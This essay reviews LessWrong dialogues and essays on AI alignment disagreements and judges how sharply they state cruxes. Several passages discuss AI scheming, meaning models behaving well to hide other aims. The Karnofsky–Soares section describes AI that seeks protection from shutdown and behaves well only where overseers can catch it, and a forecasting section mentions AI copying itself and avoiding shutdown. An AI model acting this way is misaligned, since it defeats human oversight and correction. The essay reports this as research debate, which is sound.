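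They also disagreed about whether interpretability could rule out scheming, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims. One of the sceptics argued that even if researchers rewrote a whole model as a huge program whose every step made sense, the steps might still combine into a scheme that nobody had foreseen. He thought interpretability was unlikely to cut his estimated odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field went well. A cut that large would still leave someone who started at 25% at about 3%. Habryka proposed a more modest use of interpretability, in which researchers would ask a model innocuous questions and check whether neurons associated with murder and deception fired. The sceptics liked the idea but thought a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state would work better.

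When they ran out of time, Greenblatt was "somewhat sad" that they had not reached a consensus or a crux on several claims he considered important. This was a little hard on the dialogue, since they had agreed on a measure and Nanda had named a number that would change his mind. They had also discussed a project on why models refuse some requests, using Llama 2 7B Chat. A week later, Andy Arditi published initial experiments on refusal in that model and linked to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*

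### The argument in the comments, and since

Some of the best arguments came from readers. In what he called a rant, John Wentworth agreed with Greenblatt about precision but disagreed that researchers need the whole mechanism. He would look for a small set of variables that almost exactly determine some other part of the network, so that researchers can ignore everything else. Rohin Shah replied that the field was already doing this and that it was hard.

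Lucius Bushnaq disagreed with Shah. The field's most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer of the network as a larger set of variables, only a few of them active at once. Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals using fifty quantities such as furriness, size and length of tail. A sparse autoencoder would probably find a "giraffe" variable and an "elephant" variable, but the drawing half of the network never uses either. Researchers would learn what was in the pictures but misunderstand how the network draws them.

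The user nostalgebraist answered that language models are different because they can do a vast number of tasks but do roughly one at a time, so most of their variables are idle at any moment. Sam Marks offered some evidence from sparse autoencoders that he and his collaborators had trained on a small language model, and then again after randomising the model's weights. If the tool only picked up patterns in the text, it should have found equally good variables both times, but the ones from the randomised model looked much worse. Bushnaq's comment earned 124 karma, compared with 168 for the whole dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues.

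Nanda has since moved some way towards the sceptics. In July 2025 he described his change of view to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised it as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely and now saw the field as one useful tool among many. By that May he had already written a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, and Shlegeris linked to the 2023 dialogue in a comment under it. Researchers still discuss Bushnaq's question. In February 2026 the user LawrenceC wrote in a post's title that features "aren't always the true computational primitives of a model", but that this might be fine.

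### Wentworth explains himself

Habryka interviewed Wentworth in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*. Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund and felt he should understand the work first. He thought other people might benefit from reading the explanation.

Wentworth studies natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would all form because of how the world is structured. If an AI shares some of our concepts, people might be able to find them inside it, state a goal in its internal language, and perhaps carry that goal over to a more powerful successor.

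Wentworth's main recent result concerned two models that make the same predictions using different hidden quantities. Suppose both models describe a gas, and temperature in the first model has two properties. Once you know the temperature, distant regions of the gas are independent, meaning that observing one doesn't help you predict another. You can also estimate the temperature accurately after leaving out any one region. Wentworth showed that if a hidden quantity in the second model also makes distant regions independent, it must include the temperature. He wrote this as Λ → Λ′ → X, where Λ is the temperature, Λ′ is the second model's quantity and X is everything you can observe. The arrows mean that once you know Λ′, also knowing Λ doesn't help you predict X.

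In the exact case, you can work out the temperature from either the left or the right half of the gas, so it is something the halves have in common. Once you know Λ′, the halves have nothing left in common, so Λ′ must determine the temperature. Conversely, if you can estimate Λ′ from any of several different parts of the gas, then Λ′ is a function of the temperature.

Habryka kept translating this into examples of his own, and one of them exposed a problem. Wentworth had said that the typical genome of oak trees meets the conditions, since you can estimate it from a few oaks. Habryka asked him to imagine carving his social security number into two oaks. You could then recover the number from any collection that left out at most one oak, so the number seemed to be part of what it is to be an oak. Wentworth called it a great example. He would exclude the number by requiring an estimate that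 still worked after you removed more than one tree. He added that if you carved the number into enough oaks, it would become part of the concept, because people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

Habryka and Wentworth had one mild disagreement, about what Wentworth should do next. Wentworth wanted to build rough products from his theory, because almost nobody had usefully built on his written work and fewer than half a dozen people had found technical problems in it. He also worried that publishing would be dangerous in exactly the cases where his ideas were most useful. Habryka thought six people was "kind of decent", and that publishing proofs helps researchers find out whether they are right. Wentworth agreed in principle but kept his plan. The dialogue gave Habryka the much clearer account of the research that he had wanted.

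### Whether goodness is a natural abstraction

In 2026, the researcher davidad made a bolder claim about natural abstractions, saying that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models had grasped what it means to be good and no longer just mirrored human values. In the *Dialogue* about this claim, his partner held that no human or machine has discovered such a concept. The two seem to have used LessWrong's dialogue editor, since one offered the other full edit rights so he wouldn't have to ask for each change.

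The partner thought people reason well about morality only in narrow domains close to their ordinary experience. The partner also thought that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better than others, or what to do about abortion and embryo selection. Davidad addressed the last two. On embryo selection, he distinguished sharply between shrinking the gene pool and expanding it, and between forcing people and giving them options. The partner thought coercion mattered much more than the gene pool, and that the hard part was getting people to trust whoever chose the criteria. This detailed disagreement did not settle whether davidad was reporting a discovery or an opinion.

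They got closer when the partner asked why davidad believed in the concept at all. He had believed in it long before language models existed, grown doubtful between 2016 and 2023, and regained his confidence over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". The partner had expected this. They thought people get answers from language models that reflect their own psychology, and that those who get nothing useful stop talking to the models. Davidad said many readers would decide whether to listen to him at all mainly on this point.

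Davidad's partner did not want to psychoanalyse him in public after he had spent 45 minutes kindly answering questions, and proposed instead that they discuss how anyone should weigh hours of conversation with a language model. The partner compared such conversations to spending all day with any other source that is not tied to reality, and thought nobody's brain has guardrails against the effects. Davidad thought you could treat the models' answers as data, by comparing versions of a model and testing explanations against what they wrote. He readily agreed that checking abstract ideas against observation is crucial, but neither of them gave up their thesis in this exchange. Changing the subject was tactful, but it made the question less precise. Some disagreements depend on whether to trust a particular person's judgement, which is hard to discuss in a dialogue published under both people's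 names.

### Secrecy and research style at MIRI

Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) used the feature a few weeks before its public launch to write *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Kwa had spent a year on a small team at MIRI led by Vivek Hebbar, with Soares as a loose mentor. Bird Concept and Raemon, both of the LessWrong team, asked him how it had gone.

Kwa was underwhelmed. The team repeatedly took up problems, found them intractable or irrelevant, and dropped them after a few days or months. Soares met with them for about four hours a day, one week in six, which Kwa thought left far too long between corrections. Kwa also found him hard to communicate with and became reluctant to voice disagreement. On reflection, Kwa did not much resent Soares and thought he had acted reasonably given his views.

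After three days, Kwa's colleagues joined the dialogue. Jeremy Gillen objected to the tone. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but he said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He found Kwa's complaint about a lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was much of what they were there to learn. In his own work, for example, he had wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. Peter Barnett pointed out that the agent could not plan to gather evidence, and each repair exposed another fault. The team eventually rediscovered the reasons for some of MIRI's older work, which taught Gillen a lot even though others already knew them.

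Kwa answered that a learner should choose problems easy enough to succeed at least half the time, and that the team had not come close to that rate. Hebbar replied that he did have a problem concrete enough to work on, though it was nowhere near formally defined. Such a problem depends on a particular intuition, so one person can make progress on it without being able to pass it on to anyone else. On this account Kwa and Hebbar could both be right, since the team had concrete problems but not all of its members could see them. Barnett placed himself somewhere between Kwa and Gillen. He thought the team had lost months on things Soares did not find promising, but that he himself had become much better at thinking about alignment.

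The day before Hebbar replied, Kwa had asked more broadly whether people can get much better at this early, confused stage of research, and whether alignment has too little of it. He thought people could perhaps get better at it, but that the field mainly needed more data. In the 1940s, he said, John von Neumann got some way towards explaining heredity from first principles, but researchers needed X-ray images to find the structure of DNA. The user aysja objected in the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that theory had guided that search. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued in 1944 that the molecule of heredity must be stable like a crystal but must not repeat, since a repeating pattern can't carry much information. Kwa had also claimed that physicists would easily have discovered relativity if they had had enough data, but after reading aysja's comment he added a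 note beside that claim saying he had changed his mind about it.

Kwa understood that the team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas, because his way of thinking might help AI companies build more capable systems. The whole point of the project was to absorb that way of thinking, so the team had trouble telling which ideas were its own. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about where it came from, so they hardly shared anything.

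One team member later roughly estimated the danger, giving perhaps a 15% chance that the ideas were useful for building AI. If they were, there was a 15% chance that they would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if its members talked to lots of people. The combined risk was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without. During the project, this person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both figures. Soares commented that under his agreement with Hebbar, the team owed its discretion to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares. He had tried to tell them so, perhaps without success, so they may have spent a year following a stricter rule than he had set.

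Kwa also drew a diagram that explains much of the wider disagreement over which research counts as safety work, with AI capabilities on one axis and alignment progress on the other. To use invented numbers, suppose AGI is a hundred steps of capability away, and a popular kind of research yields one step of alignment for every two of capability. It can deliver at most fifty steps of alignment before AGI arrives. If alignment takes thirty steps, this research is worth pursuing. If alignment takes eighty, the research leads to AGI before alignment is solved, and only slower work that yields more alignment per step of capability could help. Two researchers can therefore agree on what a project will produce but disagree about whether it is harmful, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

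Kwa had hoped readers would discuss questions like these, but most of them discussed how Soares treats people, and the LessWrong team planned to move many of their comments elsewhere. Kwa was "a bit sad" about this.

### Whether to campaign for a pause

By the end of his time at MIRI, Barnett was wondering whether to give up technical work for communications and politics. Holly Elmore had already chosen politics and was organising protests in favour of pausing AI development, while Rob Miles made YouTube videos about AI safety. Bird Concept, who then went by jacobjacob, was undecided about protests and brought the two together for a three-way dialogue in October 2023. They began *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* in writing, then switched partway through to a spoken conversation, which they transcribed.

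Miles had been to a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco with a sign that said "Careful Now", because he wasn't sure what else would fit that he could fully endorse. He found it almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. He thought that most technology turns out well, since it gets people more of what they want, but that AGI is different because it might get more of what *it* wants. He worried that campaigners weakened this argument by adding complaints that apply equally to the internet, since opponents can answer the weakest point and appear to win.

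Elmore replied that a slogan has to point in a direction, and people don't read it as a detailed policy. She said that someone who sees "Pause AI" learns that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. She wanted developers to have to show that their systems are safe, instead of everyone else having to show that they are dangerous. She thought waiting a bit longer for AGI in exchange for more safety was a fair trade for most of the world, and she herself considered it worth losing some decades.

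They tried out several cruxes. When somebody suggested adding "but not sure" to the slogan, the reply was that this might be a crux, because "that's a terrible idea". Miles thought the benefits of ordinary AI were closer to one. They located the disagreement after they had started speaking aloud, when Miles separated two questions they had been treating as one. He said he was now convinced that pausing is better than not pausing, but not that *advocating* a pause makes the world better. Elmore said one of her fellow organisers held roughly the reverse view, and was surer about advocating a pause than about the pause itself.

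Miles then said he was so unsure about advocacy because you can take a technical problem apart, but a political push often has the opposite of its intended effect, and nobody gets enough feedback to learn why. A note in the transcript marks the idea that advocacy is intractable and the technical problem isn't as a possible double crux. Miles compared the situation to a group project at school, where doing all the work yourself seems easier than organising the others. Elmore, who trained as a biologist, said that real technical problems are not like that, because you can run the same protocol sixty times and see it fail the same way before it suddenly works. Miles granted that technical problems in school projects are artificially easy.

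His reluctance also came from a deeper fear that people who argue to win start to believe their own simplifications. He compared looking for the truth on a hard question to working in a semiconductor clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. Elmore thought people can switch between the two, and objected to the suggestion that she had slid into protesting because it was easy or fun. She said that it had mostly been unpleasant and that nobody else would do it.

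At the end of the dialogue, Miles and Elmore compared how their views had changed. Miles was moving towards the view that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy is a failure of rationality by their own standards, though he was not fully convinced. He still did not want to campaign himself, but he wanted somebody to. Elmore had not changed her mind about protests. She had become surer that people around her disliked advocacy for reasons of taste, and was glad to have finally heard someone say so.

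Miles conceded more in the comments on his dialogue with Elmore. He had argued that technology usually does more than activism, with reliable birth control as an example. When a reader brought up covid, Miles agreed that humanity had solved the technical problem superbly and still failed overall because of politics, though he wanted more than one example. Another reader compared AI to an aeroplane whose engineers see a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic failure, and said you wouldn't board it even to see your family. A third reader thought Miles was only asking campaigners not to ban phone calls along with the flight.

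Elmore continued her quarrel with the people around LessWrong in a later interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*. She discussed her disagreements with Yudkowsky and others, as well as what she thought was missing from the site's mood.

### Thinking through a plan together

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* was more like a planning meeting. In November 2023, davidad discussed his proposal with Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, Bird Concept, and Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a 2008 roadmap to emulating the brain. Davidad wanted to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, perhaps before 2040. An alignment researcher uploaded this way could work much faster than a biological one.

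The participants looked for problems that could make the plan fail. Davidad worried most about the proteins in nerve cell membranes, which control how the cells turn chemical signals into electrical ones. He was about 70% confident that they would be an obstacle, compared with about 30% for glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Researchers can tell the proteins apart under a microscope by labelling each kind with its own combination of fluorescent colours, but nobody had shown that this would work for enough kinds. Another participant worried more about the cycle of experiment, scan and simulation. A simulation can fail because of a bug, a bad scan or something nobody thought to measure, and researchers might keep adjusting its settings without ever learning which.

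Bird Concept asked davidad to calculate the cost, which he did for two kinds of imaging. Both begin by expanding the tissue elevenfold in each dimension, which turns 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain and spinal cord into about 1.9 cubic metres.

| | Light-sheet microscopes | X-ray beamlines at a synchrotron |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one machine to scan everything | about 6 million years | about 3,000 years |
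| Machines needed to finish in 10 years | about 600,000 | about 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total for machines | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The X-rays are far faster but can't distinguish many kinds of protein. They would be enough only if the shape and size of a nerve cell's parts reveal which proteins it has, so a fortyfold difference in cost depends on one biological fact. Researchers would still need microscopes to check that fact, but only on samples from each area of the brain. Finding a fact like this is very useful to anyone planning the project. It works much like a crux, except that none of the participants took the opposing view.

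The opposition came from readers. One pointed out that davidad's argument for ignoring slow processes in the brain relied on how quickly people react, while most thinking that matters takes minutes and may depend on the brain changing as it learns. A day after the dialogue, Steven Byrnes responded with an essay, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, in which he doubted that anyone could copy a brain without first understanding how it works.

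*What's next for the field of agent foundations* was a similar conversation about strategy. Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a third participant, Matt, each opened with one to three things they believed or were confused about, such as where the field stood and what was holding it back. One of them hoped that people from many disciplines would work on the subject and that a few would discover something fundamental. They also discussed whether the field's name was cursed, and considered "Agent Mechanics" as a replacement. With so many openings, participants can easily keep adding thoughts without answering one another. *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, which Habryka wrote with his colleague kave, also seems to belong with these dialogues, judging by its title.

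### Who argued elsewhere

Yudkowsky and Christiano, the main opponents in the MIRI conversations, took part in none of these dialogues. Soares appeared in Kwa's dialogue mostly as its subject, and replied to it afterwards. Habryka had wanted to read a dialogue in which Yudkowsky and Wentworth worked out what to do next. Wentworth wrote about his differences with Yudkowsky in June 2024, but alone, in the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*.

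In the comments on *Announcing Dialogues*, Habryka also asked for someone to explain why he should spend more time on Quintin Pope's critiques. Pope disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training, which MIRI's researchers use to argue that an AI that behaves well may stop doing so when its abilities jump. Habryka thought the critiques made some valid points but missed his cruxes, and he suspected they were meant for people with opinions like his. A dialogue with Pope could have settled this, but Pope does not take part in any of these dialogues either.

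## Judging whether dialogues state cruxes more sharply than essays and replies

LessWrong's dialogues were not an especially good way to produce new cruxes. The most useful cruxes in the timelines dialogue had already appeared a year earlier in the footnotes and comments of an essay. Dialogues were more useful for finding out whether the other side agreed that something was a crux, which an essayist can only guess. But people sometimes found this out through ordinary comments too, and the most carefully stated disagreement came from two people who argued in private and then edited a summary together.

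### A test of sharpness

There is no standard measure of how sharply people have stated a crux, so here is a simple one based on the definition of a double crux. A reader can ask four questions:

- Is it a definite proposition that could turn out to be true or false?
- Do both sides accept it as a crux?
- Has each side said how far it would move them?
- Can somebody check it, ideally by a certain date?

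If Ana says that the bridge "depends on whether people need it", her statement meets none of the criteria. It would be much better to say that her confidence in the plan would fall from 80% to 30% if the traffic survey in May forecast fewer than a thousand drivers a day. Ben still has to say how that forecast would change his own view. If he only cares about the herons, the forecast is not a double crux, but they both know that before they pay for a survey.

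A crux can pass this test and still not matter much. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad had definite terms, a set date, and odds agreed in advance, but Christiano doubted that it would reveal much about takeoff.

### Timelines in an essay, a dialogue and a comment thread

Cotra had written an essay about timelines a year before Habryka's dialogue, so the two are easy to compare. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, whereas before she had pictured AI that could automate science in general. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made AI research ten times faster could help build it in one. She also no longer thought that the first transformative AI would have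 to learn new skills efficiently.

In a footnote to her essay, Cotra wrote that a model would show evidence of efficient learning if, after training on a number of video games, it learned to play an unfamiliar one decently with a few hours of experience. The participants in the 2023 dialogue discussed nearly the same test. The essay therefore already contained a testable claim, but not what anyone else thought of it. The dialogue added that the claim was a crux for Erdil and Cotra but not for Kokotajlo, though nobody said by how many years they would change their forecasts. A reader then opened a forecasting market on the question.

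The "compute overhang" also came up in 2022. A reader noticed that Cotra's probabilities rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that companies could increase their spending on training quickly because they had started from a low level. By the 2040s or 50s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would find it hard to keep increasing their spending at the same pace. The reader agreed, but thought she should spread the slowdown over more years because its timing was uncertain. By the time of the dialogue, Cotra expected companies to spend tens of billions on a single training run within three or four years. The essay and its comments already contained the argument about a slowdown, and the dialogue added Kokotajlo's view that AGI would probably come before the slowdown.

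The essay was better in one respect, because in it Cotra calculated how much her own evidence had moved her. Her probability had risen from 15% (odds of 15 to 85) to 35% (odds of 35 to 65), so her odds had roughly tripled. Her 25% for Kokotajlo's median scenario and his own 50% also differ by a factor of three in odds. To agree with him during the dialogue, she would have had to move about as far as she had in two years of thinking and talking with other researchers, including Kokotajlo.

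The strongest argument for the dialogue comes from the biases Cotra listed in her essay. She constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, though she thought most people outside her circle would say they were too short. She also spent far more time imagining worlds with fast AI progress than worlds with slow progress. An essayist who admits to lacking critics on one side still has to find one. In the dialogue, Erdil filled that role by describing a slow world, which Cotra found plausible. She gave a 15% chance to that world or a slower one.

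Writing in turns does not guarantee that questions get answered, however. Kokotajlo asked Erdil to name a coding task that would shorten his timelines if AI could do it by 2025. Erdil answered the accompanying question about why his median was so late, but did not name a task. By then they were discussing several other things, and nobody asked again.

One comment thread under the published dialogue stated a crux about as sharply as the dialogue did. A reader argued that AI would not be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within four years because it could not handle a software project that takes a skilled person a week. The reader thought current models lacked long-term memory and the ability to work by exploring and revising. Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on both. He said that if he had not seen such progress in four years, he would admit that he had been "totally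 wrong about something". He proposed a bet. The reader was willing but warned that good targets are hard to set, and suggested one based on how long a coding AI could work independently.

Within a few comments, two people agreed on a crux and one set himself a deadline, but they had not yet settled on something to measure. The dialogue probably helped, since the reader could start from a definite question and three known positions. But Kokotajlo and Erdil did better still at a dinner, which readers learned about from a comment. There they agreed on a test with a deadline and a rule about who would update.

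### Whether AI can safely do alignment research

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their first chat in 2021 discussing whether an AI could help with alignment research without becoming dangerous, but neither said what result would change his mind.

Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares took up almost the same question a year later. Soares had said that Karnofsky's draft essay series left out one of the main difficulties of alignment, and the two argued at length on Slack. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and they revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky thought they had probably spent more time on the summary than on the conversation.

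The write-up starts with what they agreed on. They considered an AI dangerous if it is powerful, seeks things like resources and protection from being switched off, and does not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as deploying a bioweapon. They also thought that training an AI to get ambitious results would teach it to seek those things but to avoid terrible actions only where its overseers could catch it. They disagreed about whether gentler training could produce an AI that made real progress on alignment.

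Karnofsky proposed a deliberately simple case in which developers take a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it a little further, perhaps for ten episodes, to act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a fully faithful copy of Alice would be safe.

Soares expected the copy to go wrong by acquiring Alice's general habits more reliably than her scruples. The model would first learn shallow facts about her, such as her favourite colour. These would stop helping once her research reached new ground, so to predict her there the model would have to learn more general habits, such as removing obstacles and reconsidering what she is trying to achieve. Such habits are everywhere in human behaviour and serve almost any goal. Her scruples would be harder to learn because someone with terrible aims would usually behave the same way. Even a person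 who secretly wanted to conquer the world would not normally murder strangers for their money. Beyond its training data, the model would correct mistakes in its general habits because they hold it back, but nothing would correct mistakes in its scruples.

Karnofsky doubted that useful alignment research needs so much reflection, and thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid outrageous acts. He put Soares's confidence at around 85%, and could imagine reaching about 70% himself if he thought about it in much more detail. He thought humanity might get lucky if this kind of training had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, but would need large advances in interpretability, oversight or training methods if the chance was 10% or less.

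They then listed observations that should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should update if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a good alignment paper. By "good" he meant at least as good as the 20th percentile of a list of more than a dozen papers and posts he named. Karnofsky would update if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

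This is a clear improvement on the 2021 chat. The propositions are fairly definite, and Soares endorsed the descriptions of his view after reviewing the whole text. But neither man said how many percentage points he would move, and Soares did not commit himself to Karnofsky's yardstick. He considered a lot of alignment work "obviously hopeless" and was less optimistic about getting a clear signal. Karnofsky saw that they might disagree about whether a paper was impressive, and that each would then see the result as support for his own view.

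The summary also leaves out some of the reasoning. A later reviewer could not tell why Karnofsky thought it would be so much easier to avoid catastrophe than to capture human values, and found little support for this in the text. Soares said his confidence came from a sort of game he had played against himself. One player describes how the AI goes wrong, the other points to training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one has to say something far-fetched. He admitted it is hard to agree on who has won. This game would suit a written dialogue, because readers could judge each move.

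### Guessing someone else's crux

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) tried to identify the sources of his disagreements by himself. He introduced the "delta", a small difference in belief that explains most of the larger ones. He compared it to two copies of a program that are identical except that one setting is 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. The programs may give very different results, but arguing about each result separately would waste time. A delta explains why two people disagree, and a good one is often also a crux, which is something that would change somebody's mind.

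Wentworth guessed that his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about natural abstraction. He thought Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to think in concepts so alien that nobody could reliably translate human concepts into them. In that case, an AI could not faithfully follow instructions or protect "humans" in our sense of the word, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this. By those figures, this scenario alone accounts for about 10–20 percentage points of Wentworth's own estimate of doom.

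This is sharper than much of what people wrote in dialogues, but Yudkowsky only partly accepted it. He replied that an AI might well have a concept of electrons. He was more worried about concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", and he included human values among these. He guessed that more of their disagreement lay in a separate problem, whether current machine learning methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose. Wentworth doubted this because he did not expect those methods to work either. In just two comments, they had corrected Wentworth's guess and found a point of agreement. In his longer dialogue with Habryka about natural abstractions, Wentworth explained the mathematics much better, but Habryka was there to understand the idea, not to dispute it.

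In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced another disagreement to how easy it is to check other people's work. He thinks most things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways buyers do not notice and manufacturers therefore have no reason to fix. He argued that if people cannot judge an air conditioner, they will struggle to judge alignment research they have delegated to AI. If checking is easy, delegation makes sense. Users would also have already noticed most bad software, leaving AI fewer quick improvements to find, so progress would be smoother. That would explain some of Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky about takeoff as well.

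The moderator who curated Wentworth's essay admired how much it explained with a single difference, and asked somebody on Christiano's side to say whether the description was accurate. Wentworth could not settle that question himself by writing clearly.

Readers did make the claim more precise. One pointed out that almost anybody could find a flaw in a product with enough effort, so the question is how much effort it takes. The same reader thought Christiano's claim was that checking something is easier than making something equally complex, not that people can easily check everything. Another suggested looking for simple questions on which the two views give different answers. Wentworth replied that his view was "very testable" but would take a lot of work to test, because it makes weak predictions about many things, each of which would need close study. The discussion then moved on to whether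 choosing a fridge belongs to NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check, which did not bring anyone closer to a test.

The table applies the four questions to these examples.

| Conversation and proposed crux | Definite? | Accepted by both sides? | How far would it move them? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's essay: AI learns an unfamiliar video game | Yes | Nobody else had answered | Not stated | Yes |
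| Timelines dialogue: the same test | Yes | Cotra and Erdil, but not Kokotajlo | "Substantially" for Erdil | Yes |
| Comments on the dialogue: memory and exploratory work | Fairly | Yes | Kokotajlo would admit a serious mistake | They were still looking for a measure |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky: safe AI help with alignment | Partly | Ngo only | Not stated | No |
| Karnofsky and Soares: AI writes a good alignment paper | Fairly | Partly | Direction only | Only if they agree on what is good |
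| Wentworth on Yudkowsky: alien concepts | Yes | Partly, but Yudkowsky named a bigger one | To about 99% doom for Wentworth | Not easily |
| Wentworth on Christiano: ease of checking | Partly | No answer from Christiano | Wentworth would mostly agree with Christiano | Yes, at great cost |

### Readers' verdicts

In December 2023, when a developer asked users how they felt about LessWrong, several brought up dialogues. One found them generally low in quality and thought the good ones were closer to interviews, in which somebody had something to say but found it easier to tell a curious partner than to write a post. This user wanted a different name, without the word "dialogue". Another called some dialogues interesting but most of them "meh", and a third found the whole feature confusing. A fourth thought dialogues were a great feature. A fifth had enjoyed some but felt that the site had a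 lot to read, and wanted more summaries of what people agreed on.

The moderator who curated Kwa's dialogue about MIRI liked that it could present the participants' views side by side, without anyone having to "squeeze them into a unified narrative" as they might in a jointly written post. The moderator also valued it for covering things people had been discussing in person but seldom online. The moderator co-authored the dialogue, so was not a neutral judge, but the point about presenting views side by side is a good one, because Kwa and Gillen remembered the same year very differently and a joint essay might have hidden that.

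A dialogue that presents participants' separate accounts can be worth reading even if it doesn't state their cruxes sharply. These two aims can conflict, because participants who are content to leave their accounts side by side don't have to say which claim would change their minds. Readers who want to understand a project may prefer the separate accounts, while those deciding which side to believe will usually want a crux.

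### The format and what came with it

The timelines dialogue had advantages besides the editor, including a facilitator who kept asking for cruxes, forecasts drawn beforehand, expert participants and an approved summary. Karnofsky and Soares gave numbers and agreed on a summary without using the dialogue editor, and their write-up does better than most dialogues on the four questions. Davidad and his partner had no facilitator or forecasts and did not find a shared crux about goodness. Habryka moderated the interpretability dialogue, in which Nanda named a figure that would make him less optimistic about his field.

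These examples suggest that numerical forecasts and an approved summary do more to sharpen cruxes than typing in the same document. There are too few examples to be sure, and people willing to give forecasts may already hold positions that are easier to identify. A better test would be to give similar pairs of people the same question and ask only half of the pairs for forecasts first.

It also matters who checks the summary. In the overview at the top of the timelines dialogue, Habryka wrote that much better transfer learning would move all the participants substantially towards shorter timelines. According to the summary that all three had approved, Kokotajlo did not consider this a crux. Someone who read only the overview would think that all three shared it.

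Kokotajlo's later experience is the best evidence that the conversation may not be the most useful part. When he and others repeated the scenario exercise, participants said the discussion was less valuable than having to write out their own median scenario, so the organisers mostly dropped the discussion. This is only Kokotajlo's report, with no figures, but it makes sense. People who have to write down what happens each year soon notice where their view is vague, even without an opponent, though they still need one to find out which parts anybody disputes.

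tsvibt, in *Better debates*, proposed more elaborate support. Debaters would meet for several rounds, so that they could collect data and think in between, and each would bring a "second", an ally who already knew the position and could look things up. One set of helpers would check facts, map the argument and keep a list of stated cruxes, perhaps on a big screen. Facilitators would ask whether a claim was a crux, point out when someone had avoided a question, and get debaters to paraphrase each other. Occasionally each debater would attempt an Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that it could pass for the opponent's own.

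Some of this would have helped in the timelines dialogue. A helper with a list could have reminded Erdil that he still owed Kokotajlo a coding task. Another could have looked up what Moravec predicted in 1988, since Erdil had not read the book. Erdil also supported his view with reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses. When somebody asked about the version that could see images, he could cite only a stranger's Twitter post. Readers tried it themselves. One thought GPT-4 played fine, another beat it in three turns, and a third tried for about an hour to make it play perfectly and failed. They found that it knew the rules but missed obvious wins, which was a more precise version of Erdil's point.

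tsvibt described these ideas as armchair speculation and recommended testing them first on concrete questions, such as whether to take a particular food supplement. They would also be expensive. A debate with two seconds, a fact-checker and a facilitator takes at least six people, while LessWrong had trouble enough finding two who were free on the same evening. A single facilitator who keeps a list of cruxes and unanswered questions would probably provide most of the benefit.

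### Two exercises outside LessWrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal search for cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

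Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions the groups found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. This question does well on all four parts of the test, including the one that LessWrong's dialogues usually neglected, because the participants said how far the answer would move them.

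Arithmetic shows why such questions are so hard to find. Suppose a concerned forecaster would go from 20% to 30% if the evaluator found these abilities, and down to 15% if not. To be consistent, the forecaster must give the finding a one-in-three chance, since a third of 30 plus two-thirds of 15 is 20. Suppose also that a sceptic stays near zero either way. If the sceptic also gives the finding a one-in-three chance, both expect the gap to stay at about 20 points on average, because the possible rise and fall cancel out. If the sceptic gives it only a 10% chance, the sceptic expects the other forecast to fall to 16.5% on average, closing 3.5 points of the gap.

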